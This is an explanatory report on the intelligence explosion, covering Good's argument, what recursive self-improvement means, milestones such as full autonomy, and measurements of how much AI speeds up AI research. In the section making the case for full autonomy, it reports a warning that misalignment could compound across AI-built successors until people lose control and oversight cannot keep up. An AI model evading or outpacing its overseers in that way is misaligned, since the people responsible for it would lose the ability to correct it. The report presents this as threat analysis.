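# The intelligence-explosion threshold and the acceleration of AI research

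## What the intelligence explosion claim says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of advances arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades mostly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists wrote about the idea, but it has since become a practical matter for the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026.

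The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that speed matters even if better AI is coming anyway, because faster progress would probably help the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Capabilities would advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond. A lead of a few months over a rival would also become a much wider gap in capability.

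### Good's argument and the gap in it

Good starts from a definition and gets to the explosion in very few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better than itself.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn.
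5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". He does not state the fourth step, and Ord points out that Good takes it for granted.

The third step is fairly solid. Because people built the first machine and it designs better than they do, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. A minor objection is that Good compares the machine with any single person, while large teams build modern AI systems, but a company could run many copies of the machine. The fifth step is much weaker, because the earlier steps don't establish how much better each new machine would be, how soon it would arrive or what it would cost.

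Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, the improvements can shrink so quickly that ability never passes a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 150, the next 175 and the next 187.5, with each gain half the one before. The scores keep rising but never reach 200.

If the gains do not shrink and each machine is twice as capable as its predecessor, the speed of growth depends on how long each round of design takes. Capability grows about 4,000-fold in a year if a round takes a month, but the same growth takes 24 years if a round takes two years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, measured from an improvement in AI to its use in making the next one. He considers it neglected in the recent models.

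In an essay three years earlier, Good (1962) guessed that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the expense. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then reach the baby Newton and better. The record since then gives some reason to doubt that the last step would add so little to the cost, at least with today's methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR (an organisation that measures what AI systems can do), cite an estimate that the computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a machine could design its successor but building it took five times as many chips, the successor would be delayed until those chips were available.

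The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and filled part of the gap with a premise he called the proportionality thesis. As quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), the thesis is that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". This would rule out dwindling gains like those in the series above, but it doesn't specify when an explosion would happen or what it would cost. The thesis is also an empirical claim that needs testing, because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a better designer may then get no further than a worse one did earlier. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good's "unquestionably". In their models, the explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the machines run short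 of another necessary input.

### The two-phase picture and the alternative

Many readers have taken from Good the idea that AI history has two phases. People do the research until a machine can do it without them, and after that machines design machines. Good describes the same sequence in his abstract, where he writes that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". The question is then how long it will be until the first such system, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* puts it in those terms. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "no-human-involved AI R&D" to mean a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously.

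AI has played a larger part in the first phase than the picture suggests. Favaro and Clark describe a gradual handover at Anthropic. People wrote everything in 2021; from 2023 they copied snippets from chatbots; from 2025 agents edited whole files; by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. Favaro and Clark give no date for the last stage, "closing the loop". One can accept that the handover has been gradual and still think the final step is the decisive one.

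Those who take the alternative view ask how much faster research goes with AI labour than with the same people and computing power but no AI. They also ask how steeply the difficulty of improving algorithms rises as the easy improvements run out.

The two views can rank the same events differently. Suppose one laboratory replaces all its researchers with AI systems that at first work at the same pace. A second laboratory keeps its researchers, who still choose every experiment, but uses AI to advance three times as fast. On the two-phase picture, only the first laboratory has crossed the threshold, but someone who measures speed would say that only the second has changed the rate of progress so far.

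### What AI progress is made from

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Its first input is labour, which Anthropic divides into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Until a few years ago, people did almost all of both. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models.

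Computing power, or compute, enters in three places, and a shortage in one is a different problem from a shortage in another.

Training compute goes into the run that produces the finished model. Experimental compute goes into trying out ideas, mostly in runs whose results customers never use. By one estimate, experimental work used 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 per cent. Inference compute runs a model once it exists. In AI research, that means running AI workers, so inference compute limits how many a laboratory can run and for how long. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what laboratories spend on it, but they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

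Data is another input, and economists disagree about how scarce it will become. Some expect a shortage of high-quality data to limit capabilities, while others argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data.

The last ingredient is the stock of methods itself. Algorithmic efficiency, for which economists write *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability:

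*A* = 1 / (training compute needed for that capability)

If a new method needs a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. As a rough indication of how far this can go, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, on its basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out at roughly two and a half times a year. Efficiency and training compute, *T*, are often treated as interchangeable, so that capability depends on their product *A* × *T*, the "effective compute". A laboratory that triples its efficiency and doubles its training compute then has six times the effective compute it had before. (The assumption may not hold exactly: some researchers find that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small.)

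### Once round the loop

Suppose a team finds a training method that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute. This is about a year's worth of progress on the main stage of training, based on one prominent study's estimate of a threefold yearly gain. The laboratory could use less compute, but more likely it keeps all its chips busy and trains a model that would have needed three times as many under the old method. The new model is more capable, so the laboratory uses it for its own research, running many copies on inference compute. The copies write code, find bugs, and launch and analyse trials on experimental compute. If this helps, the team finds its next improvement sooner than it would have with the old model, which completes one cycle of the feedback loop.

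Anthropic tests the last step of this loop on a small scale whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world training speed-ups, because the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The results do show that AI systems can now make the kind of improvement that feeds back into AI development, at least when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result.

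The loop can weaken at every step. The new model might be better at conversation but hardly better at research. There may be too little inference compute to run many copies, or too little experimental compute to test what they propose. People can also slow the loop. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

An improvement can also increase the number of AI workers. Some methods reduce the compute needed to run a model, so the same inference compute supports more workers of the same quality. Much recent mathematical work covers only this case, which Ord calls an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, in which the workers multiply without getting any cleverer. He regards these mathematical models as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could always put part of its effort into making the workers cleverer as well.

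Economists use elasticities to measure the strength of the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires one per cent more researchers and finds improvements 0.5 per cent faster as a result, the elasticity of improvements to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 for larger changes, the laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of discovery, because 4 to the power 0.5 is 2.

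Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, on whatever scale one has chosen, and that a one per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovering new improvements by 0.3 per cent. A one per cent gain in efficiency then raises the rate of discovery by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues build their whole analysis from products of this kind. One very small elasticity can make the product small even if the others are large.

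### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularised in the 2000s. People use it for different things. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill sorted the uses into three in a note for METR on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with others.

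Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) whenever models' capabilities help to make better models. In this sense, RSI has been going on for years. Ord's examples include a 2016 project in which AI found better optimisation methods for training neural networks. At its broadest, this usage covers nearly every technology that has helped to improve itself.

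Others keep the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage growth rate keeps rising instead of staying constant. METR's example is Nathan Lambert, who sets three conditions in *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects: models keep improving themselves and producing further models, each round brings larger gains than the last, and the process loses no efficiency to friction. He thinks the third will fail. He expects models to become central to AI development, but he also expects more agents and more compute to bring more waste and repetition, and the trend to look closer to linear in hindsight.

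Favaro and Clark set the third and most demanding standard, which is that a system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet".

So, depending on what each writer meant by recursive self-improvement (RSI), the same facts could support saying that it was long under way, that friction would prevent it, or that it had yet to begin. Clark has used the term in two senses. In his newsletter, also in June 2026, he distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity. Cunningham and Whitfill abandoned RSI as a technical term.

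This report uses the term in its first and widest sense, which is also Ord's: any feedback from AI's capabilities to the development of better AI, whether people still do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether progress speeds up or soon dies out. It uses separate terms for two stronger ideas. Full automation means that AI does all of AI R&D at least as well as human researchers, with no human labour needed. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or compute.

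Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as happens in certain equations. This report calls that a finite-time singularity and uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean years of progress in months or less. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equations could still describe a long stretch of very fast growth before something stops it.

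## Choosing what to watch for: full autonomy, speed or self-sustaining growth

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Three events are common in these forecasts, and one of them has to be measured against the human-only baseline, the pace research would have with the same people and computing power but no AI help.

| Milestone | Reached when | What it leaves open |
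|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | An AI system can design and build its own successor with no human help | How soon the successor arrives and how much better it is |
| Speed | AI progress runs at some chosen multiple of the human-only baseline, say three times | Whether people still do part of the work, and whether the pace lasts |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute | How fast progress is to begin with, and when the acceleration ends |

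The progress multiplier is the ratio of actual progress to the human-only baseline. Any particular value is a somewhat arbitrary milestone, since a forecaster could as easily choose two or ten as three.

Cunningham and colleagues divide full autonomy into automatability and automation. They define R&D as automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Automation happens only when laboratories hand the work over to AI, which regulation or slow adoption may prevent. Because of the cost condition, if a system can do everything a research team does but needs chips worth ten times the team's salaries, the team's work is not yet automatable.

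Their test for self-sustaining acceleration is whether, with staff and chips fixed, a one per cent rise in a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency raises its yearly efficiency gain by more than one per cent. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 50 a year, which is growth of 50 per cent. Once efficiency reaches 200, it must rise by more than 100 a year for growth to have sped up. The percentage increase in the yearly gain for each one per cent rise in efficiency is called the elasticity. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls, however much of the work AI does.

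Passing this test doesn't guarantee fast progress. With an elasticity of 1.1 and efficiency initially tripling each year, the pace would take about four and a half years to double. The acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. For instance, if low-level code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed.

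All three milestones are hard to observe. Every leading laboratory now uses AI, so nobody can directly observe how fast research would go without it. No laboratory holds its staff and chips fixed either, so outsiders need a model to work out whether growth would sustain itself. Outsiders may also miss full autonomy, although it looks simpler to observe. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written in early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely out of public view, and probably without one recognisable event.

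### The case against waiting for full autonomy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that people usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that the worse version already has a large effect. So AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that being smart enough to self-improve "is not a crucial threshold", because he expects AI to improve AI by doing R&D much as people do and to get better at it gradually. Systems would make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, noticing problems and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of research.

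Christiano admits that he states most of this list without argument, so readers have to look to the earlier essay for his reasons. He also thinks gradual change can be fast, and writes in the same list that AI's share of intellectual work could easily go from a tiny minority to a large majority over a few years.

Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described how this might happen in *AIs accelerating AI research*. She thinks the two-phase picture is "probably too all-or-nothing". When she wrote, in the days of GPT-4, some researchers she knew had begun to hand simple tasks to chatbots, and one put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down. Each new generation of models can take over harder tasks, which makes the next generation easier to build, and people then hand over more. The field could already be moving much faster by the time people drop out altogether.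 Cotra leaves open how much of the acceleration would come before that point, so her argument shows only that full autonomy could come late in an explosion.

Some formal models also treat automation as a matter of degree. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, divide AI R&D into many tasks and track the automated share as it rises from 20 to 100 per cent.

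In a debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more general reason to expect few sharp thresholds. He argued that people will always do whatever AI cannot, which smooths out the effect of each new ability. Yudkowsky accepted something like this but used it to explain why he expects little effect on GDP until AI is powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely. Which of them is right depends partly on whether the people who fill the gaps slow down everything else.

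In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered the idea of mediocre self-improvement by comparing the feedback to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows if each is 1.001 times the size. He thinks two AI systems of almost the same quality could likewise lie on opposite sides of a threshold, and that they might arrive only a month or an hour apart.

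He is right that feedback can have a threshold, but that threshold depends on the strength of the feedback, not on the share of work automated. A laboratory could cross it with people still doing a tenth of the work, or automate everything and stay below it. The speed of growth after the crossing also depends on how long each round of feedback takes. If each round multiplies a quantity by 1.001, the quantity needs about 700 rounds to double. A round takes a fraction of a second for neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction, but if a round of AI development took a month, doubling would take about 58 years.

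The last work left to people could be trivial or decisive. At present much of it is choosing goals, where Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and skilled people. In April 2026 the company published a test in which Claude-based agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from the weak supervisor's own performance (0 per cent) to that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100 per cent). Two researchers had reached about 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

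Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It asked various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

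If a laboratory had automated 95 per cent of its research tasks, an outsider could not tell from that figure alone whether the remaining 5 per cent was a formality or was crucial to making the next model any good. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without ever acquiring good research taste, and full autonomy would be a poor sign of when the speed-up began.

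Laboratories may also keep people involved for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Ball points out that teams compete for scarce compute and settle their claims through bureaucracy and internal politics, which he thinks are much harder to automate than coding. A government might require a human signature on every large training run. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Companies there face little regulation of this work and already automate as much of it as they can. Even a two-year delay could matter, though, because an entire intelligence explosion could happen in that time.

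Finally, full autonomy does not determine how fast research progresses, and the possible speeds vary widely. Ball assumes that laboratories will soon automate much of their work and considers how this might affect their efficiency gains, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts at about fourfold a year for a single laboratory. The yearly gain might rise by 20 per cent, double or, in an extreme case that Ball thinks unlikely, increase tenfold. Because efficiency gains compound, these figures overstate the change in speed. A laboratory that improves 40-fold in a year instead of fourfold makes the progress that used to take it about 2.7 years, so its efficiency improves 2.7 times as fast. By the same calculation, Ball's doubling makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and his 20 per cent increase makes it 1.13 times as fast.

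### Four cases in which the milestones come apart

Growth in efficiency can slow even when AI systems do all the research. In this example, a laboratory hands all its research to AI systems that match its staff, and its stock of chips stays the same. The easy improvements have gone, so a one per cent rise in efficiency raises the yearly gain by only 0.6 per cent. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate has dropped to about 40 per cent of its starting value.

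An intelligence explosion could happen without full autonomy. Suppose people do 5 per cent of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and AI does the other 95 per cent a hundred times faster. Work that used to take 100 weeks now takes just under six, and people's share takes five of those weeks. Research runs about 17 times faster, and if progress keeps pace, a decade's advances arrive in about seven months. The laboratory would need enough experimental compute to support the faster research.

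Progress can speed up because of compute alone. Suppose new data centres let a laboratory's training compute grow 12-fold in a year instead of fourfold, while its researchers, working without AI, improve the algorithms threefold, as they did the year before. Effective compute then grows 36-fold instead of 12-fold, but the progress multiplier is still 1, because the human-only baseline includes the new chips. Outsiders could easily mistake this for a speed-up caused by AI. Ball expected 2026 to bring faster progress than any earlier year, partly because every frontier laboratory was about to bring far more computing power online.

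Over several years, AI also affects how much compute is available. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better models bring in more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips are used to train better models. If that loop were strong enough, it could keep progress accelerating even if AI did none of the research. That growth would fail a test of self-sustaining growth that holds compute fixed, so anyone forecasting "self-sustaining" growth should state which inputs they hold fixed.

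If compute is scarce, a system capable of building its own successor may barely speed up AI research. For example, a laboratory might employ 1,000 researchers and have a system that can do every task they do, but be able to spare only enough inference compute to run the equivalent of 200 researchers. It would keep all its staff, and its research labour would grow by a fifth. It could run more AI workers only by taking chips away from the experiments those workers need.

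### The case for full autonomy

The best argument on the other side comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If people do 5 per cent of the work at their old speed, research can never run more than 20 times faster, however good the AI is. If AI does its tasks 1,000 times faster than people did, automating the last 1 per cent of the work adds more speed than automating the other 99 per cent. Research runs about 10 times faster while people do 10 per cent of the work, 91 times faster while they do 1 per cent and 1,000 times faster when they do none.

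The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the threshold earlier. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined the "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. People can still contribute after the crossover, but less than the AI does.

If human and AI contributions simply add up, the feedback gets stronger as AI's share of the effort grows, but the last step to full autonomy, from 99 to 100 per cent, hardly matters. At the crossover AI supplies half the effort, so doubling its contribution raises the total by 50 per cent. The same doubling raises the total by 90 per cent when AI supplies 90 per cent of the effort, and by 100 per cent when it supplies everything.

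The importance of full autonomy therefore depends largely on whether AI labour can replace human labour or has to wait for people to finish their part of the work. Real laboratories probably fall somewhere in between. As AI takes over tasks, staff can move to those that remain, so 1,000 people who used to do everything can all work on the last 5 per cent. This raises the limit on how much AI can speed up research if the remaining work can be divided well among many people. Code review probably can be, but 1,000 people are unlikely to choose a laboratory's research direction much faster than ten would.

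Full autonomy would also remove a limit on the size of the workforce. Skilled researchers are scarce and take time to recruit. Once AI does all the work, the number of workers depends on how many chips the company has and how efficiently it uses them. Anthropic therefore expects that compute and the discovery of efficiencies will then entirely determine the pace of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI workers used a fixed share of those chips, their number would more than triple each year even without better methods, and any method that halved the compute each worker needs would double it again. Laboratories already run AI workers, so part of this effect comes before full autonomy, but it reaches full strength only when the work no longer has to wait for people.

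Full autonomy would also matter even if the progress multiplier were low, because people might be less able to notice misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a model's makers intend). Anthropic describes misalignment as rare in today's models but warns that it could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. People have some chance of noticing this while they still choose the experiments and read the results. In a fully automated laboratory, Anthropic expects people to move into oversight and verification. That would help only if they could keep up with what they were checking.

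Even Cotra, who rejects the two-phase picture, treats full automation as especially important. In her first post, she says AI will probably make people fully obsolete soon after it automates all AI research.

Full autonomy is also easy to state, which matters if governments are to act on it. Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expects a system that could be told "Make a better version of yourself" and would then do it completely autonomously. Anyone can understand that without the explanation that an elasticity above 1 requires.

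It may be hard to agree on when full autonomy has been reached. In her 2026 post, Cotra proposes a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient AI population: AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. But she also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do some tasks and nobody is sure how hard they would be to replace. Full autonomy in AI research would probably have a similar period, unless a company took every researcher off a project and waited to see what the AI systems produced.

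The progress multiplier and the strength of the feedback are better indicators of how near an intelligence explosion is than full autonomy, which can arrive without much of either. Autonomy is worth tracking mainly because it affects human control and because human judgement might be the bottleneck in AI research.

### How the choice changes the forecast

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports his estimate of 30 per cent by 2027 and notes that he bases his case mainly on benchmark trends.

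Clark's wording mixes what a system can do with what it is used for. R&D that "happens" without people is already automated, but his definition requires only a system that "could plausibly" build its successor. Axios reported the same forecast as a model "fully training its successor", which sounds like something a company has done. A laboratory with a capable system and too few chips to replace its staff would meet Clark's definition but perhaps not Axios's.

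METR (2025) published forecasts about speed that August, from a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. Earlier work often measured performance by how well a model predicts text, but this misses the gains from training models to reason. METR instead based the question on how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of different models.

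Tripling the pace would take a very large change. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Fitting three years of that growth into one would multiply effective compute by 1,728 (12 × 12 × 12). If training compute still grew only fourfold that year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 432-fold, which would normally take about five and a half years. Both groups in METR's survey thought a significant acceleration in physical compute unlikely, so most of the extra growth would have to come from better algorithms.

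Clark's 60 per cent and the experts' 20 per cent are compatible. If a tripling could come only after full autonomy, the two figures would imply a one-in-three chance that autonomy, if it arrives, brings a tripling by 2029. In the other cases, autonomy would arrive too late to have much effect by then, or scarce compute or diminishing returns would keep the pace down.

The gap between the numbers also reflects who answered and when. Clark is one person, and his company builds these systems and has a commercial interest in their success, though he says he formed his view from public information. METR's figures are medians from two groups and are about nine months older. Opinions about speed have changed since then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 update on software engineering, the author had expected frontier progress to be a bit slower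 in 2026 than in 2025 but now expects it to be a decent amount faster, partly because AI has become more useful for AI R&D at a lower level of capability than the author had thought. METR's respondents might also give higher figures today.

A newer forecast of speed, the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the current trend lasts through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months. The author thinks this would probably let AI companies run their internal R&D about twice as fast, after which capabilities would improve faster, soon reach a broadly human level and go beyond it in 2028–2029. In this forecast, a large speed-up comes before AI matches people and helps bring that about.

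OpenAI has set its public targets in terms of autonomy. As Ball described them in early 2026, the company envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. The second target also falls around early 2028, but OpenAI could meet it without speeding up research much, or miss it even if research had doubled in speed.

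## Measuring the speed-up over a human-only baseline

If a laboratory's researchers work three times as fast as they did two years ago, some of the speed-up may come from the people it has since hired, the chips it has bought and the rivals' papers it has read, rather than from AI. The human-only baseline excludes these effects by comparing work with and without AI while keeping the people, the compute and the date the same.

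Each of these conditions is harder to meet than it sounds. People choose different work when they have AI, so a fair comparison lets them choose their own tasks both with and without it, instead of assigning the same list. The baseline's compute has to include the chips that now run AI workers, because without AI the laboratory would use those chips to let its human researchers run more experiments. The date matters because the pace of 2024 is a poor guide to how fast people would work without AI in 2026. They would have better tools and more published ideas, but many of the easy improvements would already have been made.

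### Share of work, time saved, uplift and progress

Published figures usually describe one of four easily confused quantities. The crudest is the share of work that AI does, such as the 80 per cent of merged code that Claude writes at Anthropic. A high share doesn't guarantee a large speed-up. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time writing code and AI now writes all of it instantly, they work only 1.25 times as fast.

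Time saved compares the hours a finished piece of work took with AI to the hours it would have taken without AI. Uplift is the value of the work a researcher gets done with AI divided by the value of what they would get done without it. The two measures can differ a great deal, because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick to do.

Suppose an engineer with AI finishes five of her usual tasks and ten minor ones in a five-day week. Each usual task is worth 1 and would take a day by hand. Each minor task is worth 0.1, and the ten together would take 15 days by hand. All the tasks would have taken 20 days without AI, so AI sped up this set of tasks by a factor of four. But without AI she would have done only the five usual tasks that week, worth 5 in total. With AI she produced work worth 6, so her uplift is 6/5, or 1.2.

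Small changes to the question can change the answer again. If her usual tasks took four of the five days, and the question covered only work she would have done anyway, the correct answer would be 1.25.

Time saved can overstate or understate the value of work done by AI. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. Measured by time saved, the fixes count as four years of labour, but their value is whatever the company gained from having fewer errors, which could be a lot or a little. Time saved can be too low a figure when AI makes possible valuable work that nobody could have done by hand.

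The progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up AI progress itself. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses a version that covers only algorithms. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The same speed-up gives a smaller multiplier for AI progress as a whole, which also depends on compute. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and training compute quadruples, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress makes effective compute grow 36-fold a year instead of 12-fold, so it doubles only 1.44 times as often.

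Most measurements start from time saved or uplift. Uplift normally exceeds the gain in progress, mainly because experiments still have to wait for chips.

### Randomised trials

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The result is now out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025.

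A second trial began that August, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning developers' task time by 18 per cent, making them about 1.2 times as fast. The confidence interval ran from a cut of 38 per cent to an increase of 9 per cent. For the new recruits, the cut was 4 per cent, and the interval also included no effect.

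METR considers these figures unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share declined to take part if it meant doing half their work without it, though METR's lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also deterred some. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent told METR they left some tasks out of the study. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

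Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide nearly all of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a speed-up of 1.8. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial shows no speed-up. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound for these developers.

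It is harder to tell in which direction other problems bias the estimate. Some developers started a task, found they had to do it without AI and never finished it, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several agents at once while working on something else, so they could not say how long each task had taken. The quality of the finished work also differed between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it was forbidden.

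Even with full cooperation, a trial of this kind would not quite measure uplift. Developers choose their tasks before they learn whether they may use AI, so the list falls somewhere between what they would choose to do with it and without it. The participants also work on open-source software and, unlike researchers in a frontier laboratory, don't depend on scarce chips for their experiments.

### Surveys

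Surveying people is much cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and tried to separate AI's effect on the value of their work from its effect on their speed. Its questions included how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3 times. We would expect this gap if many respondents resemble the engineer with her ten minor tasks.

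There are reasons to discount all these answers. In METR's first trial, developers believed on average that AI had reduced the time they needed by about a fifth, when it had increased it by about a fifth, a gap of 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing about this earlier result. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

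On the same question, the respondents also put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. An upward trend is plausible, but March 2025 fell during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The two results could both be right, since different people took part, but the difference is another reason not to rely on remembered gains.

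Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic asked only about projects they would have been working on regardless, which should exclude most minor extra work, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Its staff had a newer model than most of METR's respondents and know how to use it well, so the real difference between the two groups may still be large.

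Researchers can also estimate the speed-up without relying on people's impressions. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January and estimated that Claude had saved them time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on uplift. The estimate leaves out everything they did without Claude, and a tenfold time saving on tasks that suit an agent does not mean ten times as much value.

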